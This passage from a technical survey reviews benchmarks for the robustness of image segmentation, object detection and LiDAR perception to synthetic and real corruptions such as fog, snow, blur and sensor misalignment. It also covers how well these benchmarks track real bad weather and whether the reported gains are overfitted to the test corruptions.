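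Later networks are much more robust to corruption. *Global Average Feature Augmentation for Robust Semantic Segmentation with Transformers* (Rodriguez Salgado, Shen and colleagues, 2024) lists a DeepLabv3+ with a ResNet-50 backbone that keeps 48% of its clean mIoU on corrupted Cityscapes, and the largest version of SegFormer, a transformer, that keeps 81%. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a comparison of 76 segmentation models and 61 detectors, also found that segmentation models with transformer backbones cope better with corruption. It scores each model by its worst result on any corruption type, and by that measure robustness has improved more slowly than clean performance.

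"Cityscapes-C" can refer to different tests in different papers. Michaelis and colleagues use the original 15 corruption types. Rodriguez Salgado and colleagues use 16, dropping zoom blur, elastic transformation and pixelation and adding the four extra types that Hendrycks and Dietterich meant for tuning. They also leave out the two strongest noise levels.

### Results from 2026 and real bad weather

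*Suppress and Diversify* keeps a network's most stable early filters and replaces the others with altered copies. This method was also tested on detectors and segmentation networks. On COCO-C it raised the scores of five detectors, all R-CNN variants or RetinaNet, by only 0.5 to 0.7 points. Two YOLO detectors gained more, 2.2 and 1.5 points, but lost 0.7 and 1.1 points on clean images. In 2019, training on repainted images had raised Faster R-CNN's score by 2.2 points, but with a larger loss on clean images.

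The segmentation gains were larger, averaging 3.6 points on Cityscapes-C, 3.0 on corrupted Pascal VOC and 1.9 on corrupted ADE20K. The networks lost an average of about 0.9 points on clean Cityscapes images.

The usual test for real bad weather is *ACDC* (2021), a set of driving photographs with a label for every pixel. According to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), it has 1,000 images each of fog, rain and snow and 1,006 taken at night, all from Switzerland. The labels use the same 19 categories as Cityscapes. Each image is paired with a clear-weather image of roughly the same scene, matched by GPS according to *BTSeg* (2023). The clear image helped annotators label areas that darkness or weather hides.

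Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, trained many segmentation models on Cityscapes and compared their mIoU on ACDC with their mIoU on Cityscapes-C at severity 3. The correlation across models was 0.759 for the average over all 15 types. It depended heavily on the type:

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
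|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing models. That seems fair for choosing between finished models. But a generally better model will usually do better on both tests, so the correlation doesn't show that a training method's gain on Cityscapes-C will appear in real weather. The low figure for brightness is unsurprising, since the corruption makes pictures lighter.

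Most of the gain from *Suppress and Diversify* disappeared on ACDC. Across the six networks, the average change was +1.4 points at night and −0.4 in rain. CCNet gained 5.2 points at night and lost 5.4 in rain, and swings that large suggest that much of the variation is chance. Real night scenes remain very hard, with mIoU between 6 and 26 both with and without the method, compared with about 60 in fog.

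Michaelis and colleagues had found a similar difference for detection. They trained on clear-weather or daytime pictures from BDD100K, a large set of driving videos, and tested on other conditions. Adding repainted images raised the score by 0.4 points in rain, 0.6 in snow and 1.0 at night, compared with 5.0 on Cityscapes-C. The rain and snow tests had only 725 images each, and many of the rainy ones showed little more than a wet road. On Foggy Cityscapes, the score in the thickest fog rose 7.5 points, from 18.7 to 26.2. That fog is also synthetic, though designed to look realistic.

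### Are the scores overfitted to the same corruptions?

Detection and segmentation tests that reuse ImageNet-C's 15 corruption types share the weakness that Mintun and colleagues found in it. Michaelis and colleagues forbid training on the 15 types and supply the usual four extra types for tuning, but those four are close to the test types. Other researchers have been less careful to keep test corruptions out of training. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2021) found 18 studies, mostly of classifiers, that trained on corrupted images, and in ten of them the test corruptions appeared to match the training ones.

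Newer work has continued to adopt this design. *Test-Time Adaptive Object Detection with Foundation Model* (2025) describes Pascal-C and COCO-C as widely used for testing adaptation. *COD10K-C* (2026) applies eight corruption types at five severities to pictures of camouflaged objects, and comes with a training method that also uses corrupted images.

Rodriguez Salgado and colleagues did try dissimilar corruptions for segmentation. Their training method, CWFA, leaves the pictures alone and disturbs the network's internal values. For each feature map $c$ it takes the average value $\bar x_c$ over all positions, scales the list of averages to a fixed length $\epsilon$, and adds the result at every position:

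$$\hat X_{c,j,m}=X_{c,j,m}+\epsilon\,\frac{\bar x_c}{\|\bar x\|_2}.$$

They tested six sizes of SegFormer on Cityscapes-C and on Cityscapes-C-bar, which applies nine of the ten ImageNet-C-bar corruptions to the same street scenes. The table gives the gains in mIoU. The last column leaves out single frequency noise and blue noise sample.

| SegFormer size | Gain on Cityscapes-C | Gain on Cityscapes-C-bar | Gain on the other seven types |
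|---|---|---|---|
| B0 (smallest) | 8.2 | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| B1 | 8.9 | 6.5 | 3.2 |
| B2 | 8.4 | 7.3 | 2.6 |
| B3 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 1.6 |
| B4 | 3.6 | 6.3 | 1.9 |
| B5 (largest) | 2.6 | 5.1 | 1.5 |

On average, the gains are almost as large on the dissimilar types (6.2 points) as on the usual ones (6.5). But the two noise types account for 60 to 80% of the gains on the dissimilar types. The largest network's score on single frequency noise rose from 31.4 to 56.9, while its scores on brown noise and Perlin noise fell slightly. As with classifiers, the networks mainly became more resistant to fine patterns.

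The comparison has other limits. All six networks scored lower on Cityscapes-C-bar before the change, so they had more room to improve there. Rodriguez Salgado and colleagues also chose the training schedule that did best on Cityscapes-C.

They also trained the same networks with AugMix, without its Jensen-Shannon loss. Average mIoU on Cityscapes-C rose by 2.3 to 6.4 points, but mIoU under defocus blur fell at every size, in one case from 63.7 to 47.1. On ImageNet, AugMix had lowered the error on all 15 corruption types. The missing loss, the different task or the way they adapted AugMix to pixel labels could explain the difference, but an augmentation's results on classifiers evidently don't reliably predict its results in segmentation.

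Rodriguez Salgado and colleagues also tested how well protection against one corruption type transfers to others, by fine-tuning the smallest SegFormer with one type at a time. When the training type is a noise or a blur, the "other types" below exclude that whole family. I used the published results to calculate the matching scores for the model before fine-tuning.

| Training corruption | Same type, before | Same type, after | Other types, before | Other types, after |
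|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 25.3 | 66.2 | 54.4 | 56.9 |
| Motion blur | 59.8 | 68.5 | 46.5 | 47.7 |
| Fog | 65.6 | 73.6 | 48.1 | 48.0 |
| Snow | 22.4 | 67.1 | 51.0 | 57.3 |

Training on noise, blur or fog barely helped with corruptions outside the same family. Snow was the exception, and about two thirds of its benefit to other types was on the four noises, perhaps because small bright flakes resemble noise.

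For detection, COCO-Degradation comes closest to a set of dissimilar corruptions. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) assembled it from existing code in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, combining 19 ImageNet-C types with 24 distortions from research on how people judge image quality and 16 camera or system failures. They did not select the additions for being unlike ImageNet-C, and some have the same names as ImageNet-C types. Gaussian blur, for example, appears in two versions whose severity levels don't match, so they measure how much each version changes the image instead of relying on the severity levels.

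The added distortions may also be easier. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* found that ImageNet-C's corruptions generally hurt detectors more than the image-quality distortions did. A fair test of overfitting would take detectors trained with and without a robustness method and evaluate them on new corruption types that are about as hard for an ordinary detector as the old ones. Nobody seems to have published such a test for COCO-C.

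## Corruption tests for 3D scenes and point clouds

ImageNet-C corrupts photographs without using depth, so its fog hides a nearby dog as much as the hills behind it. Real fog hides distant objects more, and real blur depends on how far away each object is and how the camera moves. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) introduced 3DCC, a set of 20 corruptions, most of which use the geometry of the scene. Other benchmarks corrupt 3D measurements directly, mainly the laser scans that many driving systems rely on. Nearly all of these corruptions are simulated, and only a few have been compared with real recordings.

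### Fog and blur computed from depth

A depth map gives the distance from the camera to the surface shown in each pixel. Some image collections include measured depth. For ordinary photographs, Kar and colleagues estimate it with MiDaS, a network that predicts depth from a single picture. They then compute fog with the standard optical model:

$$I(x)=R(x)\,t(x)+A\,\big(1-t(x)\big),\qquad t(x)=e^{-\beta d(x)}.$$

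Here $R(x)$ is the clean value of pixel $x$, $d(x)$ is its depth, $A$ is the brightness of the fog, and $\beta$ is the fog's thickness. The factor $t(x)$ is the share of the surface's light that reaches the camera.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.02 per metre and $A$ is 0.8. Two cars stand 10 and 100 metres away, and each has a dark panel of value 0.2 and a light panel of value 0.6.

| Distance | Share of light $t$ | Dark panel | Light panel | Difference |
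|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| 100 m | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.05 |

The near car keeps 82% of its contrast and the far car keeps 14%. ImageNet-C's mildest fog would leave both cars with about 40%, ignoring its cloud pattern.

For defocus blur, the code cuts the scene into layers by depth, keeps one part sharp, blurs each layer according to its distance from that part, and puts the layers back together. Motion blur takes more work:

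1. Use the depth map to place every pixel at its position in space.
2. Choose a path for the camera.
3. Render the scene from several points on the path, and fill in surfaces that the original photograph did not show.
4. Combine the views into one picture.

When a camera moves sideways during an exposure, nearby objects blur more than distant ones. If the focal length is 200 pixels and the camera moves 5 cm, an object one metre away shifts by 10 pixels and one ten metres away shifts by one pixel. ImageNet-C's motion blur would smear both objects by the same amount.

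### What 3DCC and ImageNet-3DCC contain

3DCC includes fog, two kinds of focus blur, two of motion blur, three lighting changes, three video-compression or transmission faults, and four changes of viewpoint. One type shrinks an object, and another hides it behind a second object. The remaining three are noise types that do not use depth.

For each corruption type with a counterpart in ImageNet-C, Kar and colleagues matched the strengths of the two versions using structural similarity (SSIM), a standard measure of how much an image has changed. At each severity, both versions have the same average SSIM to the clean images. This makes the comparison fairer, although corruptions with equal SSIM can still differ in how hard they are for a network.

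ImageNet-3DCC applies 12 of the types to the ImageNet validation photographs. *A Probabilistic Framework for Lifelong Test-Time Adaptation* (2022) describes it as having five severities and 50,000 images per type, the same layout as ImageNet-C. Changing the viewpoint or hiding one object behind another requires a full 3D model of the scene, which ImageNet photographs lack. The ImageNet version therefore still lacks hidden objects, the gap that Laugros and colleagues had pointed out.

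### Results on existing models

Most of the 2022 experiments use networks that estimate depth or surface normals (the direction each surface faces) instead of classifiers. Training with DeepAugment, repainted images, adversarial examples or ImageNet-C's corruptions lowered the error on 3DCC, but every network still had a much higher error there than an ordinary network had on clean images.

Robust training methods for classifiers ranked broadly the same on ImageNet-3DCC as on ImageNet-C, with two notable differences. Adversarial noise training beat AugMix on ImageNet-C but only matched it on ImageNet-3DCC, and adding AugMix to DeepAugment helped much more on ImageNet-C. Noise training's lead had also shrunk on ImageNet-C-bar. Later, the filter-replacement method in *Suppress and Diversify* lowered mCE on ImageNet-3DCC by an average of 1.7 points, less than half its gain on ImageNet-C.

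Kar and colleagues argue that 3DCC and ImageNet-C overlap little. For a subset of corruptions, they measured how strongly the errors caused by each pair were correlated in a network that predicts surface normals. The average correlation was 0.32 between two ImageNet-C corruptions, 0.28 between two from 3DCC and 0.30 between one of each. The differences are too small to be good evidence that 3DCC is more varied, but the figures do suggest that it doesn't just duplicate ImageNet-C.

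They also tested how realistic the corrupted images are. Labelled photographs with real corruptions are scarce, so they compared their focus blur on 200 images with blur made in Adobe After Effects, a commercial program for photorealistic effects. One network's errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.80, higher than the correlation for ImageNet-C's defocus blur. In another test on 1,280 images, errors with estimated depth and with true depth had a correlation of 0.79. Estimated depth therefore seems adequate for generating the corruptions, but the After Effects test compares their blur with a better simulation, not with real photographs.

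### Training with depth-aware edits

Researchers can also use the same corruptions to train networks. *Omnidata* (2021) had already reported that a surface-normal network trained with depth-aware refocusing was more robust than one trained with flat blur, even when tested on flat blur. Kar and colleagues added motion blur and lighting changes. The table gives errors for a vision transformer that predicts surface normals. The last column is an angle, and the others are on a different scale.

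| Training | Flat corruptions | 3DCC | After Effects focus blur | OASIS, ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 6.43 | 6.13 | 7.84 | 24.42 |
| With flat corruptions | 5.78 | 5.94 | 6.50 | 23.67 |
| With flat and 3D corruptions | 5.32 | 5.42 | 4.94 | 24.65 |

Training with the 3D edits cut the error on the After Effects pictures by about a quarter. A gain was expected there because the network had trained on focus blur. On OASIS, a collection of ordinary photographs, the same network did slightly worse than one trained on clean images, though Kar and colleagues caution that OASIS scores vary a lot because the dataset has few labelled points. They also show sharper predictions on YouTube videos, but the videos have no correct answers to score against.

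### Point clouds and LiDAR

A LiDAR sensor sends out laser pulses and times the echoes. Light travels about 30 cm per nanosecond, so an echo that returns after 200 nanoseconds has travelled 60 metres there and back, and the surface is 30 metres away. The distance and the direction of the pulse give the position of one point. A full sweep produces a point cloud, which is a list of such points with empty space between them.

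A program corrupts a point cloud by moving, deleting or adding points. Fog does all three. It weakens the lidar pulse on the way out and back, so at the fog thickness in the earlier example, about 67% of the light remains after a round trip to 10 metres and only 2% after a round trip to 100 metres. Distant points disappear, and droplets near the sensor return false ones.

Two benchmarks from 2022 corrupt single objects from ModelNet40, a set of computer-designed models in 40 categories, usually sampled at 1,024 points each. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition Against Common Corruptions* (2022) introduced ModelNet40-C, which has 15 corruption types, five each for density changes, noise and shape changes. Applying them at five severities to 2,468 test objects gives 185,100 samples, according to *Desensitizing for Improving Corruption Robustness in Point Cloud Classification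 through Adversarial Training* (2025).

*Benchmarking and Analyzing Point Cloud Classification under Corruptions* (2022) introduced ModelNet-C, which has only seven corruption types: scaling, small rotations, jitter, and dropping or adding points either everywhere or in clusters. Some papers call the same test PointCloud-C.

ModelNet-C forbids training with operations similar to its corruptions, while ModelNet40-C allows this if researchers disclose it. The reported scores also differ. *Robustifying Point Cloud Networks by Refocusing* (2023) reports an mCE on ModelNet-C with the network DGCNN as the baseline, as AlexNet is for ImageNet-C, while *CSI* (2023) reports plain error rates on both benchmarks. A result on "corrupted ModelNet40" is therefore hard to interpret without the name of the test, the training rule and the score.

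### Driving scenes

The tests on driving data are larger. *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* (2022) applied 25 types at six severities to 7,481 scenes, which gave 1,122,150 examples for LiDAR-only detectors. Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, included cameras as well. They sorted 27 types into five groups:

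- Weather: snow, rain, fog and strong sunlight.
- Sensor: missing points, noisy coordinates, interference between LiDARs, a reduced field of view, and camera noise.
- Motion: fast-moving objects, motion blur, and errors in correcting for the car's own movement.
- Object: missing or noisy points on an object, and objects that the program stretches, shears or rotates.
- Alignment: a camera and a LiDAR that disagree about position or time.

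A car travelling at 20 metres per second moves a metre during a sweep of a twentieth of a second. Software shifts the points to correct for this movement, a step called motion compensation. The corruption adds small errors to the software's estimate of the car's position and rotation.

Dong and colleagues made nuScenes-C and Waymo-C by applying the 27 corruption types to the validation scenes of nuScenes and Waymo, and KITTI-C by applying 24 of them to KITTI, all at five severities. The table gives average precision for five detectors on two of these benchmarks. A dash means that the test does not apply or that the benchmark lacks it.

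| Condition | KITTI-C, LiDAR (PV-RCNN) | KITTI-C, both sensors (Focals Conv) | nuScenes-C, LiDAR (CenterPoint) | nuScenes-C, cameras (BEVFormer) | nuScenes-C, both sensors (BEVFusion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84.4 | 85.9 | 59.3 | 41.7 | 68.5 |
| Snow | 52.4 | 34.8 | 55.9 | 5.7 | 62.8 |
| Fog | 79.5 | 44.6 | 43.8 | 32.8 | 54.1 |
| Gaussian noise in LiDAR | 65.1 | 82.1 | 45.8 | – | 60.6 |
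| Moving objects | 54.6 | 49.1 | 44.3 | 20.2 | 51.6 |
| Motion compensation errors | – | – | 11.0 | – | 27.6 |
| Misalignment in space | – | 43.0 | – | – | 68.4 |
| Misalignment in time | – | – | – | – | 49.0 |
| Average over types tested | 72.6 | 71.9 | 49.8 | 22.8 | 61.0 |

Motion compensation errors and a reduced field of view lowered detectors' scores the most on nuScenes-C. Detectors that scored better on clean data usually also scored better on corrupted data, and training with altered scans or images hardly helped.

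### Where the driving tests disagree

Dong and colleagues conclude that detectors that combine camera and LiDAR data, called fusion detectors, are more robust. The results on nuScenes-C partly support this. BEVFusion leads CenterPoint by 9.2 points on clean data and by 10.7 on the 21 corruption types tested on both, so most of its lead is already present on clean data. On KITTI-C, Focals Conv leads PV-RCNN by 1.5 points on clean data but trails it by 1.2 on the 19 corruption types they share. Images help when only the LiDAR data are noisy, but hurt when snow or fog degrades both sensors.

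Fusion detectors also differ in which sensor they depend on. On nuScenes-C, motion compensation errors cut TransFusion's score from 66.4 to 9.0, while FUTR3D's score fell by about half from 64.2. FUTR3D lost the most when the noise was in the images.

Results on KITTI-C and nuScenes-C differ most clearly for weather. In snow, PV-RCNN loses 32 points on KITTI-C, while CenterPoint loses only 3 on nuScenes-C. Dong and colleagues attribute this difference to the rain and other bad weather already in nuScenes, from which the detectors could learn. That explanation is plausible and resembles the argument about web images and ImageNet-C, but the results in fog are uneven. PointPillars, a LiDAR detector they ran on both sets, lost 14 points to fog on KITTI-C and only 3 on nuScenes-C, while CenterPoint lost more than 15 on nuScenes-C.

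Spatial misalignment halves Focals Conv's score and leaves BEVFusion's unchanged. The scoring rules may contribute to this difference, since KITTI-C requires a predicted box to overlap a car's true box by 70%, while nuScenes only checks the distance between their centres on the ground. The designs also differ, as Focals Conv attaches image information to individual LiDAR points and BEVFusion combines the sensors' data in a shared map of the scene. Nobody has run the same detector under both rules to separate these causes.

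*Robo3D* (2023) is a third set of tests, for LiDAR alone, with eight corruption types at three severities. The types include fog, snow, wet ground and missing echoes. The tests cover both detection and segmentation of the points. *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* (2026) scores its networks on two of these sets, using mCE relative to the network MinkowskiNet. One of the two is also called nuScenes-C, but its list of corruption types and its severities differ from those of the set by Dong and colleagues.

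### Newer tests and the check against real weather

*MultiCorrupt* (2024) provides a tool that adds corruptions to nuScenes for testing fusion detectors. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) takes 31 LiDAR corruptions from that tool and the code by Dong and colleagues. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) compares fusion detectors on KITTI-C and nuScenes-C. Because many studies reuse the same code, agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent tests would be.

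Some of the simulations are crude. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025), a test for driving models that process images and language, simulates bright light by adding noise of 2 metres to between 1% and 5% of the LiDAR points. It simulates fog using a physical model with settings of 0.005, 0.02 and 0.06. The paper calls this setting the visual range, but larger values mean denser fog, so it must be the thickness $\beta$ from the formula above.

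Training on the test corruptions is a risk here too. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes one corrupted copy of every training scan, using six corruption types at severity 4. Four of them (missing points, Gaussian noise, rain and snow) have close counterparts in KITTI-C.

Some evidence from real scans supports the use of simulated weather. Dong and colleagues chose fog and snow simulations that earlier work had found close to real data, and report that detectors' results on them were consistent with results in real bad weather. They accept that a gap remains, partly because real conditions combine, as when a car meets snow and an unusual object at once. Real recordings are a poor substitute for a controlled test because they come from other cities, vehicles and sensors, so a low score may not be due to the weather. *OmniLiDAR* (2026) describes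 newer attempts to generate bad-weather scans with diffusion models, which many image generators also use.

The case for the other groups is weaker. Misalignment certainly happens, since the sensors used for ONCE, another driving dataset, needed recalibration almost every day. But that doesn't show how large the simulated errors should be. The same problem applies to motion compensation, the most damaging corruption for several detectors, because its effect depends directly on the size of the error the designers chose.
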